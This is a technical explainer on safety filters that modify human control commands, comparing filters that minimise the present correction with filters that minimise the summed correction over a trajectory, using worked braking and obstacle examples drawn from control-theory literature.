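# Safety filters that change a person's commands: least change at each step or least change over the whole trajectory

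## What a safety filter does to a person's commands

A safety filter sits between a person's commands and a machine. It checks whether each command keeps the machine safe and changes the command if not. In *Data-Driven Safety Filters*, Wabersich, Taylor and colleagues describe filters on a semi-trailer truck, a robot arm in an industrial kitchen, and a racing drone that a pilot flies at 100 km/h. This design is attractive because it is modular. The filter needs no model of what the pilot is trying to achieve, and the pilot can fly freely until a command would lead to harm.

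Every change a safety filter makes to a command intrudes on the person who gave it. Most filters make the smallest change that works at that moment, which can mean doing nothing until only a large correction will work. Others accept small, early changes to make the corrections over the whole trajectory smaller.

### Command and correction

Some cars, at least for research, have no direct connection between the driver's steering wheel and pedals and the rest of the car. Many times a second, a computer reads the wheel and pedals and sends the car either those values or altered ones. Lidard and colleagues (2025), in *Safety with Agency*, ran a study with 83 people using a wheel and pedals in a realistic racing simulator. Sahin, Yazoglu and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Conditioned Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability for Adaptive Safety Filtering*, put a filter on a full-size electric car and told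 a professional driver to try to leave a marked corridor.

The *command* is the input the driver asks for, written u_human,k at time step k. In many experiments an automatic controller stands in for the driver, so in the technical literature this input is called nominal, desired or uncertified. The filter applies an input u_k, and the *correction* is the difference, u_k − u_human,k. If the driver asks for ten degrees of left steering and the filter applies four, the correction is six degrees to the right. A driver steers and accelerates at once, so the correction has two components, which must be combined to compute its size, ‖u_k − u_human,k‖. Sahin and colleagues scale the steering and drive-force components by their respective limits before combining them.

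*Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) divides the filter into three parts. A monitor tests the command. A fallback policy, such as braking hard, can keep the car safe starting from any state the filter allows it to reach. An intervention scheme determines what the car receives when a command fails the test. Designs differ mostly in the test and the intervention scheme.

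### Acceptable states and recoverable states

The monitor should not test whether the car is about to touch the wall.

The *constraint set* contains the states that are acceptable now, regardless of what happens next. A car's state is everything about it that matters for predicting its motion: position, heading, speed and rate of turn. For a car on a track, the constraint set might contain every state in which the car is between the track edges and within its speed limit. If a car is travelling at 20 m/s towards a wall too wide to steer around, and its brakes can remove 8 m/s of speed each second, it needs 20²/(2 × 8) = 25 metres to stop. At that speed, 10 metres from the wall, its state is still in the constraint set because it has hit nothing, but no input from the driver or the filter can prevent the crash. According to *Human-AI Safety* (2024), the fundamental problem of safety-critical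 control is that actions that break no rule at present can still lead to states from which failure is unavoidable.

The set that matters is therefore the *viability kernel*, the smaller set of states from which some permitted sequence of inputs keeps the system in the constraint set for ever. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) uses this name; Wang and colleagues and Oh and colleagues call it the maximal safe set. How much smaller it is than the constraint set depends largely on speed. Wang and colleagues computed it for a model car with a top speed of 1.5 m/s on a track within a 6-by-4-metre area. As the car's speed rises, the positions from which it can recover lie farther from the track edge, because a faster car needs more room to stop or turn.

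It is useful to have a number for how far inside the kernel a state lies. The standard one, written V(x) for a state x, comes from a branch of control theory called Hamilton–Jacobi reachability:

V(x) = the maximum, over all permitted input sequences, of the smallest safety margin along the resulting trajectory.

In the braking example, a car 40 metres from the wall can stop with 15 metres to spare, so V is +15. From 10 metres away, it would stop 15 metres past the wall's surface if the wall were not solid, so V is −15, even though the present margin is still +10. V is positive inside the kernel, zero on its boundary, and negative where failure is certain. Computing V exactly becomes impractical as the number of state variables grows, so many working filters protect a smaller set inside the kernel. For those filters, "the boundary" means the edge of that smaller set.

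### Two objectives

In most states several inputs are safe, and the filter needs a rule for choosing among them. A *least-change filter* chooses the safe input closest to the command. At each step k it solves

minimise ‖u_k − u_human,k‖²

over the inputs that satisfy the safety constraint. Nothing in this objective refers to step k + 1. The alternative is to choose the whole sequence of inputs so as to

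minimise ‖u_0 − u_human,0‖² + ‖u_1 − u_human,1‖² + … + ‖u_{N−1} − u_human,N−1‖².

This total is the *summed correction*, and N, the number of future steps the filter takes into account, is the *horizon*.

Wabersich and colleagues define an ideal safety filter using a version of the second objective. Their version adds up the size of the correction, rather than its square, over all future time, and its only limits are the permitted inputs and the constraint set. It doesn't need to mention the viability kernel, because a trajectory that stays in the constraint set forever never leaves the kernel. They also explain that engineers can rarely build this filter because the driver's future commands are unknown, some starting states have no solution, and the total correction may be infinite, for instance if the driver keeps pushing on the wheel indefinitely. Practical designs therefore use a finite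 horizon and some forecast of the commands.

Why would the two objectives ever disagree? Because today's correction changes the state in which tomorrow's command arrives. Let J(x) be the *cost-to-go*, the smallest summed correction still needed from state x onwards, and suppose for the moment that the driver's command depends only on the state. Then

J(x) = the minimum, over safe inputs u, of ‖u − u_human(x)‖² + J(next state).

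A least-change filter minimises the first term and ignores the second. If a command passes the safety test, the first term is zero and the filter lets the command through, however large the cost-to-go of the state it leads to. *Non-Myopic Safety Filtering with Learned Intervention Cost-to-Go* (Autenrieb, Spiller and colleagues, 2026) points out that making each correction as small as possible does not necessarily minimise their sum. *Inverse Optimal Safety Filters* (Krstic, 2021) had already called the standard least-change design "myopically optimal", although the long-run objective in that paper also rewards distance from danger, so it is not quite the sum of the corrections.

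Wabersich and colleagues compared safety filters in a ten-second simulation of an inverted pendulum, a rod balanced on its end. For the first six seconds, the command was full torque in alternating directions, which would have broken the constraints without a filter. A simple switching filter intervened repeatedly during that time. The ideal filter, which they describe as "investing", overrode the command for roughly the first two seconds and then passed every later command through unchanged. It made a far smaller total correction than any other filter they tried. However, they gave it the complete list of future commands in advance, which no driver provides.

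### When the safety constraint starts to bind

A filter's design includes both an objective and a constraint, and in particular how close to danger the system must be before the constraint rules anything out. Calling a filter "minimal" does not imply that it intervenes late, nor does "predictive" imply that it intervenes early, though the literature often suggests both by conflating the objective with the constraint.

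A *last-resort filter* acts only at the boundary of the kernel. It leaves the command alone while V(x) is positive and replaces it with a safe manoeuvre when V(x) reaches zero. In the version Oh and colleagues describe, this is the manoeuvre that does most for safety, regardless of the driver's command, so the driver abruptly loses all control. The last-resort filter is not a least-change filter, because the replacement is not chosen to be close to the command. *On Safety and Liveness Filtering Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2023) presents a gentler variant that also waits until V(x) = 0 but then picks, from the inputs that stop V from falling further, the one closest to the command.

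Other filters use a *barrier condition*, a rule limiting how fast the safety margin may shrink at each step. With h(x) as the margin, positive inside the protected set and zero on its edge, the usual form is

h(next state) ≥ (1 − γ) h(present state), with γ above 0 and at most 1.

The number γ is the *decay rate*, the share of the remaining margin that one step may use up. At γ = 1 the condition requires only that the next state be in the safe set, so the filter acts only at the boundary. At γ = 0.1 a margin of 10 metres may shrink by at most 1 metre in this step and, if it shrinks by the full metre, by at most 0.9 metres in the next. The driver can feel this as gradual braking. Wabersich and colleagues point out that a barrier filter may also modify commands that would never have taken the system out of the safe set.

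A barrier condition constrains which inputs a filter may use, but it doesn't set the objective for choosing among them. The usual barrier filter chooses the allowed input closest to the present command. Autenrieb and colleagues keep the same kind of condition as a hard limit but try to lower the total correction over the whole trajectory. The constraint and the objective can therefore be chosen separately, which gives four combinations.

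| What the filter minimises | Constraint binds at the boundary | Constraint binds earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Present correction | No change until the boundary, then the closest safe input. Example: the gentler variant in *On Safety and Liveness Filtering Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* | The closest input that also satisfies a barrier condition. Examples: Oh and colleagues; Sahin and colleagues |
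| Summed correction | Early changes only where they save larger ones later. Example: the ideal filter of Wabersich and colleagues | The same trade, among inputs that satisfy a barrier condition. Example: Autenrieb and colleagues |

A least-change filter can intervene well before the boundary, as tests on a full-size car show. Sahin and colleagues combined a closest-input objective with a barrier condition, and their filter altered the professional driver's command in 84.1% of the samples taken while the car was moving. The rate was 99% near the boundary and still 15% in the tenth of samples with the most safety margin. These rates are high partly because the driver was trying to leave the corridor, so they are weak evidence about ordinary driving. The least change can also be large, and the closest safe input was often a turn in the opposite direction from the driver's. Among the corrected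 samples with little margin left, the applied steering pointed the same way as the driver's in only 12% to 37% of cases.

A filter that predicts does not have to intervene early. *A predictive safety filter for learning-based racing control* (2021) describes a filter that plans a complete safe path for the car at every step. Apart from a term that smooths the inputs, it minimises only the change to the first input of that path. If a safe path exists after the driver's command, the command goes through. Gatekeeper, a design that Kim and colleagues review, uses prediction to postpone intervention. It simulates following the commands and then switching to a backup manoeuvre, and searches for the latest switch that still ends safely. In a simulated motorway scenario, gatekeeper searched up to six seconds ahead and left the lane-keeping controller in charge 100% of the time. The figure was 67.5%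 for a filter with the same backup manoeuvre that checked only a switch one update later, after 0.05 seconds. Looking further ahead reduced intervention here, but the simulation could predict the commands by running the controller that produced them.

The word "horizon" can be confusing because it can mean either how far ahead a filter checks for safety or how far ahead it counts its corrections. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2023) separate the two in *Multi-Step Model Predictive Safety Filters*. Their filter checks for a safe path over H future steps and counts corrections over M future steps. With M = 1 it is an ordinary least-change filter, and they observe that it may let a machine come very close to the boundary before making a large correction, however far ahead it checks. With a larger M and the same safety constraints, it intervenes earlier.

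A driver might feel the wheel move early for two reasons. A barrier condition with a low decay rate forces early corrections whether or not they reduce later ones. A summed objective produces early corrections only where its forecast shows that they reduce the total correction. The driver cannot tell from the first tug which is the cause, but the total correction over the drive may be quite different in the two cases.

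How to measure a filter's total intrusion on the person at the controls is open to dispute. Suppose one filter makes a single correction of size 4 and another makes four corrections of size 1. The first intervenes less often, the sizes add up to the same amount, and the second has a much smaller sum of squares, 4 against 16. Kim and colleagues compare filters by the set of states in which they leave the command alone, while Autenrieb and colleagues compare them by summed squares, and a design could do well by one measure and badly by the other.

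## A worked example: a car heading for a wall

A car approaching a wall shows how much the timing of a correction matters. The figures are calculated for illustration, not measured. As in the earlier braking example, the car is travelling at 20 m/s and can brake at up to 8 m/s², but the wall is now 100 metres ahead. *ReactBench-AD* (2026), a test of AI driving models, uses the same 8 m/s² as its upper limit for emergency braking. The driver touches neither the brake nor the accelerator. The calculation leaves out friction and drag, so without a filter the car would reach the wall after five seconds.

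The driver's command is zero throughout, so the correction at each moment is the braking that the filter applies. Time is continuous here, so the total correction is the integral of the squared braking over time.

### Three ways to stop

The last-resort filter doesn't change the driver's commands for the first 75 metres, which take 3.75 seconds. The car then reaches the boundary of the viability kernel, 25 metres from the wall, and the filter brakes at 8 m/s² for 2.5 seconds. A least-change filter that acts only at the boundary would do the same, because full braking is the only safe input there. The summed squared correction is 8² × 2.5 = 160.

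A *steady filter* brakes with constant force from the start. Stopping from 20 m/s in 100 metres requires braking at 20²/(2 × 100) = 2 m/s² for 10 seconds, so the sum is 2² × 10 = 40. Constant braking that begins D metres from the wall gives a sum of 4000/D, so halving the distance doubles the sum.

A *tapering filter* follows the plan with the smallest possible sum of squares. Two facts restrict every plan that stops the car exactly at the wall. The braking must remove 20 m/s in all, and the car must travel 100 metres. Each metre per second of speed that lasts for t seconds carries the car t metres, so the 20 m/s must last five seconds on average. With a(t) for the braking at time t,

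∫ a(t) dt = 20 and ∫ t a(t) dt = 100.

We minimise ∫ a(t)² dt under these conditions by attaching a constant multiplier to each one and setting the derivative with respect to a(t) to zero. This gives 2a(t) = λ − μt, so the braking must change linearly with time. Kaya (2019), in *Optimal Control of the Double Integrator with Minimum Total Variation*, derives the same linear form for a car treated as a point mass.

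We still need to find where the line ends. Lee (2026), in *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, gives the condition that when a plan's duration is free, continuing slightly past the best stopping time must not change the quantity being minimised. For this car, the braking must therefore reach zero just as the car stops, which makes the graph of braking a triangle. The triangle's centre lies a third of the way along its base. Since the centre must be at five seconds, the base is 15 seconds, and an area of 20 then requires the braking to start at 2.67 m/s². The sum of squares is 2.67² × 15/3 = 35.6. A plan longer than 15 seconds would have a slightly smaller sum, but it would take the car through the wall and bring it back in reverse.

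| Filter | Summed squares (m²/s³) | Total braking (m/s) | Peak (m/s²) | Duration (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last-resort | 160 | 20 | 8 | 2.5 |
| Steady | 40 | 20 | 2 | 10 |
| Tapering | 35.6 | 20 | 2.67 | 15 |

### The winner depends on the measure

Each of these filters is the best possible by one measure. The last-resort filter has the shortest possible plan, because removing 20 m/s at 8 m/s² takes 2.5 seconds. The steady filter has the lowest possible peak braking, because a car that never brakes harder than 2 m/s² needs at least 100 metres to stop. The tapering filter has the smallest sum of squares.

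All three plans involve the same total braking, because the driver never brakes and the filter has to remove all 20 m/s, whether early or late. The objective of Wabersich and colleagues' ideal filter doesn't square the corrections, so the three plans score equally well. The late stop scores worse only if the corrections are squared.

Nearly all of the reduction in the sum comes from starting to brake early. Tapering the braking reduces the sum by only a ninth compared with steady braking, and the car takes five seconds longer to stop.

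Engineers use all of these measures. In *Maximum Hands-Off Control*, Nagahara, Quevedo and Nešić (2014) look for the plan that keeps the control at zero for as long as possible. They prove that, under a condition called normality, the plans with the least total control also keep it nonzero for the shortest time. The car does not meet this condition, since every plan that only brakes has the same total, so a designer who minimised total braking could end up with any of the three filters. In *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) suggest comparing filters by how many seconds they are in control and how large a change they make. The last-resort filter is in control for the fewest seconds but makes the largest change. Hobbs and colleagues add that passengers may find a car unpleasantly abrupt if it intervenes only by braking at full force.

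Kaya studies another measure, total variation, which adds up every rise and fall in the control. It is 16 for the last-resort filter, 4 for the steady filter and 5.3 for the tapering filter, counting both the onset and the release of the brakes. Each figure is twice the peak braking because the braking rises and falls only once in each plan. Arithmetic cannot determine which measure best captures intrusion on a person.

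### A filter that ignores stopping distance

All three filters take the stopping distance into account. Suppose instead that a filter runs ten times a second and checks only whether the car will touch the wall before the next check. At 20 m/s the car covers 2 metres between checks, so the filter does nothing until the last 2 metres. Stopping there would take 100 m/s², more than twelve times what the brakes can deliver. Even with full braking, the car hits the wall at 19 m/s.

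This filter makes a very small correction only because, by the time it acts, no correction can keep the car from hitting the wall. Its monitor checks whether the car is in the constraint set, but it should check whether the car is in the viability kernel. A formula from Hobbs and colleagues, adapted to these brakes, gives a maximum safe speed of √(16d) m/s at d metres from the wall, which is only 5.7 m/s at 2 metres.

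A filter that ignores stopping distance can still prevent a collision. *A Reachability-based Safety Certificate for Dynamical System Motion Policies* (2026) reports robot-arm trials in which a filter based on distance alone began correcting only about 0.1 seconds before the arm's closest approach to an obstacle. A filter that looked ahead began 0.9 to 2.1 seconds before. There were no collisions with either filter, but the distance-based one braked hard.

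### The value of waiting

So far the example has assumed that the driver never brakes, which favours early correction. Most drivers heading for a wall do brake, and waiting gives them a chance to make the correction unnecessary. *Critical Zones for Comfortable Collision Avoidance with a Leading Vehicle* (Kovaceva, Murgovski and colleagues, 2023) explains that drivers may consider an early intervention a nuisance, since they might still have avoided the crash comfortably.

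Suppose that, with probability p, the driver brakes unaided at 50 metres, hard enough to stop, and otherwise never brakes. The filter has no way of telling in advance which will happen. By 50 metres the steady filter has been braking for 2.93 seconds and has slowed the car to 14.1 m/s. If the driver then brakes, that correction was needless, and its sum of squares is 2² × 2.93 = 11.7. The last-resort filter has done nothing. The expected sums are

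last-resort: 160(1 − p)

steady: 11.7p + 40(1 − p).

The steady filter has the smaller expected sum of squares unless the probability p that the driver would brake unaided exceeds about 0.91. Above that, waiting until the last moment is better. For expected peak braking, the threshold drops to p = 0.75.

The ranking reverses on the other two measures. Expected total braking is 20(1 − p) for the last-resort filter and 5.9p + 20(1 − p) for the steady filter, so the last-resort filter brakes less whenever p is above zero and equally when p is zero. Its expected duration is shorter for every p, at 2.5(1 − p) seconds against 2.9p + 10(1 − p) seconds.

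Ordinary drivers probably exceed the 0.91 threshold, even though it sounds high. They almost always brake in time when approaching a red light or the end of a car park, so a filter that slowed the car on every approach would make many needless corrections. The probability of braking in time would be much lower for a driver who had fallen asleep or had been told to test the filter by driving at the boundary.

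A filter can also delay its correction without waiting until the last moment. In this example the driver brakes at 50 metres or not at all, so the filter gains nothing by waiting beyond that point. A filter that did nothing until 50 metres and then tapered its braking from 5.33 m/s² to zero would never make a needless correction. When it had to act, its sum of squares would be 71.1, less than half the last-resort filter's 160.

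Better still is a mixture of the two approaches, which the cost-to-go makes it possible to calculate. For a car at speed v and distance d from the wall, with the driver doing nothing and the brakes strong enough for the tapering plan, the cost-to-go is

J = 4v³/(9d).

At 100 metres and 20 m/s this gives 35.6, and coasting to 50 metres doubles it to 71.1. Light braking on the way to 50 metres lowers v, and therefore J, but adds a correction that may be unnecessary. The plan with the smallest expected sum balances that correction against J multiplied by 1 − p, the chance that the filter will have to finish stopping the car. Its expected sum is 71.1(1 − p)/(2 − p).

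| Expected sum of squares | p = 0 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last-resort | 160 | 80 | 16 |
| Steady from 100 m | 40 | 25.9 | 14.5 |
| Tapering from 100 m | 35.6 | 26.7 | 19.6 |
| Nothing until 50 m, then tapering | 71.1 | 35.6 | 7.1 |
| Best mixture | 35.6 | 23.7 | 6.5 |

The tapering filter is the best of the five when the driver never brakes but the worst at p = 0.9, because it brakes hardest when the driver is most likely to make that braking unnecessary. The best mixture at p = 0.9 brakes at only about 0.5 m/s², so the car is still travelling at 18.8 m/s at the 50-metre mark. This is only slightly better than doing nothing until then, and an engineer might reasonably prefer the simpler filter, which never changes an attentive driver's commands.

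Some collision-avoidance systems already use an intermediate trigger. Kovaceva and colleagues contrast systems that act just before a crash becomes unavoidable with systems that act once the driver can no longer avoid it comfortably. If a driver is comfortable braking at up to 4 m/s², a system of the second kind would wait until the car is exactly 50 metres from the wall. Drivers do not all brake at the same point, so a filter needs some forecast of what the person will do to time its corrections well.

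### What the example leaves out

**Steering.** The wall is too wide to steer around, but many obstacles are not. According to *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023), evasive steering allows a later intervention than braking, and combining the two allows an even later one. Moving 2 metres sideways with a sideways acceleration of 8 m/s² takes about 0.7 seconds, during which the car travels 14 metres, whereas braking would require 25 metres. The last moment to intervene would therefore come later, giving the driver longer to act unaided.

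Correcting early helps even more when the car can steer. Lee calculates the smallest possible sum of squared acceleration for moving a given distance from rest to rest, which is roughly a car's sideways motion in a lane change. Doubling the time available divides that sum by eight, whereas doubling the distance in the braking example only halves the sum.

The last-resort filter stops the car exactly at the wall only if the brakes and timing are perfect. If a damp road limits braking to 7 m/s², the car hits the wall at 7 m/s. If the filter reacts a tenth of a second late, it starts braking 23 metres from the wall and the car hits it at 5.7 m/s. The steady filter keeps three-quarters of the braking power in reserve, so it could recover from either error.

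In simulations of a simple vehicle in *Timely Activation of Safety Filters via One-Step Reachability Expansion* (2026), a filter that took over at the computed boundary kept the vehicle safe in only 5 to 11 of 100 runs, because it could act only at fixed intervals. Enlarging the danger zone to allow for one interval raised this to between 67 and 89 runs. A practical last-resort filter therefore needs a margin, which reduces both its risk and its sum of squares. Constant braking from 30 metres instead of 25 lowers the sum from 160 to 133.

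The calculation assumes that the driver's command does not depend on the filter. But a driver who feels the car slowing 100 metres from the wall, for no obvious reason, may press the accelerator. If the driver asks for 1 m/s² of acceleration while the steady filter holds the car to 2 m/s² of braking, the correction is 3 m/s² and the sum over 10 seconds rises from 40 to 90. If the driver asks for 2 m/s², the sum reaches 160, the same as for a last-resort filter whose driver does nothing. Early braking might equally alert a distracted driver, who would then brake sooner and end the correction earlier.

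## Filters that minimise only the present correction

Most safety filters use the present state and the present command to minimise only the correction they are about to make. They don't predict how a driver will respond to an early correction, which is hard to do. The main designs are the last-resort filter, the barrier filter, and a predictive filter that plans a safe path at every step. They start to intervene at quite different moments, but the difference in their total corrections can be small.

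### Waiting for the boundary

The last-resort filter relies on the value function V(x), the smallest safety margin along the best trajectory available from state x. Engineers compute V in advance by working backwards. They first set V equal to the present margin in every state, and then repeatedly apply the rule

V(x) = the smaller of the present margin at x and the largest V that any permitted input can reach in one step.

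For example, a car 10 metres from the wall at 20 m/s starts with a value of +10. Its value falls with each round of updates, because every permitted input leads to a state whose own value has fallen, and it settles at −15. Once V stops changing, the states where it is at least zero make up the viability kernel. The calculation also gives a safe manoeuvre for each state, which is the input that does most to raise V.

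On the road, the filter switches from the driver's command to this manoeuvre when V(x) falls to ε, a small buffer above zero. In their pendulum simulation, Wabersich and colleagues set ε to 0.02 to allow for numerical error. They computed V on a grid of 101 angles by 201 speeds, which took a laptop about a minute. With six state variables and 100 values for each, a grid would have a trillion points.

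Engineers call this filter "least restrictive" because it intervenes in as few states as possible. Inside the kernel, any command is harmless for an instant, since the safe manoeuvre will still work afterwards. On the boundary, some commands would make failure certain, so any safety filter must block them. The name refers only to where the filter intervenes, and Wabersich and colleagues point out that its total correction is not generally the smallest possible.

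Switching can also cause chattering, a rapid alternation between the person's command and the safe manoeuvre. The manoeuvre lifts V slightly above ε, the command returns and pushes V back down, and the filter switches again. Designers therefore make the filter hold the manoeuvre for a minimum time. A longer hold reduces chattering but can keep the person from regaining control for longer than safety requires. Designers can also blend the two inputs gradually as V approaches ε.

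The idea of leaving controls alone until safety requires changing them goes back at least to *Heavy viable trajectories of controlled systems* (Aubin and Frankowska, 1985). Aubin and Frankowska studied economies and evolving species, where nobody can plan the whole future in advance. In their economic example, the controls are prices, and the constraint is that people can't consume more goods than exist. They call a trajectory "heavy" if its controls change as slowly as the constraints allow at every instant. The controls stay constant while the system is well inside its constraints. If constant controls would carry the system across the boundary, the controls change, but no faster than necessary.

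A heavy trajectory holds the old control constant, whereas a last-resort filter follows a command that the person may change at any time. At the boundary, the heavy trajectory changes the control gently, while the filter switches it abruptly.

### Slowing the approach

The barrier filter applies the input closest to the command that satisfies the barrier condition, h(x_{k+1}) ≥ (1 − γ) h(x_k). When this condition is linear in the input, finding that input is a quadratic program, which computers solve very quickly. With a single constraint, the correction is zero if the command satisfies the condition. Otherwise the filter moves the input in the direction that raises h most efficiently, just far enough to satisfy the condition. The correction therefore starts at zero and grows smoothly. In the pendulum simulation this removed the chattering, but the barrier filter protected a noticeably smaller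 set of states than the reachability filter did.

The effect of the decay rate γ is easiest to see with a machine that has no stopping distance. Suppose an operator drives a small cart towards a wall by remote control, asking for 2 m/s, and the cart can change speed instantly. The margin h is its distance d from the wall, and the filter runs ten times a second. In one step the cart covers a tenth of its speed u, so the barrier condition becomes

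u ≤ 10γd.

The filter first intervenes when d falls below 0.2/γ metres, which is 0.2 metres for γ = 1, 2 metres for γ = 0.1 and 4 metres for γ = 0.05. Halving the decay rate γ doubles this distance. Below it, the permitted speed falls in proportion to the remaining distance.

The effect of a decay rate γ depends on the length of the time step. At γ = 0.1 and ten steps a second, the cart may use up 65% of its margin in one second. At a hundred steps a second, the same γ allows the cart to use up practically all of its margin in that time.

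Many filters that act only at the boundary have no such setting. They check only whether the next state lies inside a precomputed protected set. Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues (2025), in *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions*, show how to add one when the set is convex and the machine's dynamics are linear. They scale the set up or down around a safe resting state until its edge passes through the present state. The margin h is 1 minus the scale factor, so it is 1 at the resting state, 0.3 when the scale factor is 0.7, and 0 at the edge of the original set. They then impose the barrier condition on this margin, and a decay rate of 1 gives back the original boundary filter.

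The group, at the engineering company Bosch, tested the filter on a simulated car travelling at 30 km/h with 0.3 metres of room on either side. The command was a constant, unsafe steering angle. With 20 steps a second, a decay rate of 0.05 produced an earlier and smoother correction than 0.1. On a real electric motor, lowering the rate from 1 to 0.2 had the same effect, and the calculation took at most 28 of the 150 microseconds available. The tests used automatic commands and did not compare total corrections. They show that the decay rate can control the timing of a correction, but not that an earlier correction intrudes less. The 83-person racing trial used its own version of the barrier condition.

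### Planning a safe path but counting only its first step

Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, introduced a predictive safety filter. They designed it mainly to protect machines controlled by learning algorithms, but they suggest that it could also overrule a student driver when necessary. At each step the filter does the following:

1. It reads the present state and the person's command.
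2. It searches for a sequence of N inputs that respects all the constraints and ends in a terminal set, a group of states that engineers already know how to keep safe. For a car, this could be standing still.
3. Among the sequences that qualify, it picks one whose first input is as close as possible to the command.
4. It applies that first input, discards the rest and starts again.

The filter minimises only ‖u_0 − u_human‖. The inputs from u_1 onwards must be safe but need not resemble anything the driver would ask for. A plan that ends with several seconds of emergency braking attains the minimum of zero if its first input matches the command. *Approximate predictive control barrier function for discrete-time systems* (Didier and Zeilinger, 2024) keeps this objective in a later version of the filter.

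In the earlier example of a car heading for a wall at 20 m/s, suppose the filter runs ten times a second and plans 30 steps ahead, with each plan ending with the car stopped. At 100 metres, the car can coast for one more step and still stop in time, so the filter changes nothing. The same is true every 2 metres down to 28. At 26 metres, coasting for another step would leave 24 metres, one less than the car needs to stop. The smallest sufficient correction is then about 4 m/s² of braking for a tenth of a second, after which the car must brake fully to stop in time. The sum of squares is about 158, against 160 for the last-resort filter. Planning three seconds ahead makes almost no difference to the size or timing of the correction.

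A shorter plan would have restricted the driver more. The brakes can remove only 16 m/s in two seconds, so a filter that planned 20 steps ahead could not plan a stop from 20 m/s. It would have had to keep the driver from reaching that speed.

Wabersich and colleagues' pendulum simulation showed the same effect. Of the practical filters they compared, the predictive filter made the smallest total correction with a 20-step horizon and the largest with a two-step horizon. Filters that protected larger sets of states generally corrected less, but the differences among the practical filters were small compared with the gap between them and the ideal filter, which corrected least.

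A predictive filter can also oscillate near the boundary. Didier and Zeilinger note that its output is not generally a continuous function of the state, so a slight movement of the machine can produce a jump in the correction. The backup procedure that Wabersich and Zeilinger use when the search fails could add further jumps. The filter then shortens its horizon one step at a time, which forces the machine towards the terminal set. When a full-length plan exists again, the person suddenly regains more freedom. Oscillation isn't inevitable, since the 20-step filter in the pendulum simulation behaved smoothly, but Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues designed their multi-step filter partly to reduce chattering.

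Wabersich and Zeilinger say that the filter's only task is to keep the system safe. They do not expect it to control the system well by other criteria, such as comfort.

### Optimal now but not over time

Krstic showed that the barrier filter, which makes the best correction at each instant, is not optimal over an infinite future, but that doubling its correction makes it optimal for a particular cost. This is an *inverse optimality* result, in which a researcher starts with a control rule and looks for a cost that the rule minimises.

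The simplest example in the paper is mathematically the same as the cart. Time is now continuous, and the cart may use up its margin at a rate of 100% per second, which roughly matches γ = 0.1 at ten steps a second. The two filters are

ordinary: u = the smaller of u_human and d

doubled: u = the smaller of u_human and 2d − u_human.

If the operator keeps asking for 2 m/s, both filters leave the command unchanged until the cart is 2 metres from the wall. At 1.5 metres, the ordinary filter allows 1.5 m/s, a correction of 0.5 m/s. The doubled filter doubles that correction to 1 m/s, so it allows only 1 m/s. Under the ordinary filter the cart keeps approaching the wall, with d = 2e^(−t), while the doubled filter brings it to rest a metre away, with d = 1 + e^(−2t).

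The table compares the filters over the five seconds after the cart passes the 2-metre mark. The last-resort filter lets the cart run at full speed to the wall and stops it there. The last row shows the smallest sum any safe filter could achieve from that mark, which requires holding the cart at a steady 0.4 m/s.

| Filter | Sum of squares (m²/s) | Distance from wall after 5 s (m) |
|---|---|---|
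| Last-resort | 16.0 | 0 |
| Ordinary barrier | 14.1 | 0.01 |
| Doubled barrier | 17.0 | 1.00 |
| Smallest possible | 12.8 | 0 |

The doubled filter has the largest sum of the four, even though it is the one that Krstic's theorem calls optimal. The explanation lies in the cost. Written in terms of the distance d, and for times when the command exceeds d, it is

−(final distance) + ∫ [ (u − u_human)² / (4(u_human − d)) − d ] dt.

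When the command does not exceed d, any correction carries an infinite penalty, so the filter leaves the command alone.

The cost combines a penalty on the squared correction with a reward for distance from the wall. When the doubled filter holds the cart at 1 metre, the penalty is 2²/(4 × 1) = 1 per second and the reward is also 1 per second, so they cancel out. With the ordinary filter, the cart ends up practically at the wall, where the penalty is only 2²/(4 × 2) = 0.5 per second but there is no reward, so the cost keeps rising. The ordinary filter does worse because it lets the cart get closer to the wall, even though its penalty for correction is smaller.

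The result also holds for every multiple above two, with a different cost function for each. A tripled correction would stop the cart 1.33 metres from the wall and would be optimal in the same sense. Krstic describes these filters as conservative, because they favour safety over following the command. The theorem confirms that the standard barrier filter is short-sighted, but the alternative it provides is no less intrusive.

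The ordinary barrier filter has a somewhat smaller sum of squared corrections than the last-resort filter, by about 2, because slowing the cart early spreads out the correction. This advantage depends on the operator continuing to push. If the operator was going to stop a metre from the wall anyway, the filter would still make a small, needless correction, with a sum of squares of 0.27. Accepting that correction in exchange for the smaller sum looks good for a cart that can stop instantly, but a car must start slowing much farther away, so its needless corrections would be larger.

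### Halting in front of an obstacle

Minimising only the present correction can have far worse results when there is a way round the obstacle. *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria* (Reis, Aguiar and Tabuada, 2020) showed that a machine under barrier-based control may stop in front of an obstacle and stay there, even though its goal is on the other side and the route round is clear. Researchers call this resting point an undesired equilibrium. The paper's controller combines a barrier condition with a goal-seeking condition, so it isn't strictly a safety filter, but a least-change filter can get stuck in the same way.

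Their example has a round obstacle with a radius of 1.5 metres, centred 3 metres north of the goal. Suppose the machine can move in any direction and its command has two parts. The first is a southward speed equal to the machine's distance north of the goal. The second is a speed towards the north–south line through the goal, equal to six times the machine's distance from that line.

At the northernmost point of the obstacle, the command is 4.5 m/s due south, straight into it. The closest safe input is to stand still, so the correction is 4.5 m/s, and the sum of squared corrections grows by about 20 every second while the command continues.

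A nudge to the east doesn't free the machine, because the sideways command pulls it back to the same spot more strongly than the southward command slides it farther round the curve. The machine escapes only if it gets more than about 66 degrees round the obstacle from the northernmost point. The sideways pull is six times as strong as the southward one. If it were less than three times as strong, any nudge would send the machine round.

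A filter that accounted for the total correction could push the machine past 66 degrees, after which the command alone would take it round to the goal, so the total would be finite. The least-change filter never starts this detour, because any sideways movement would increase the present correction. There is therefore no limit to how much more it may correct in total than a filter that accounts for future corrections.

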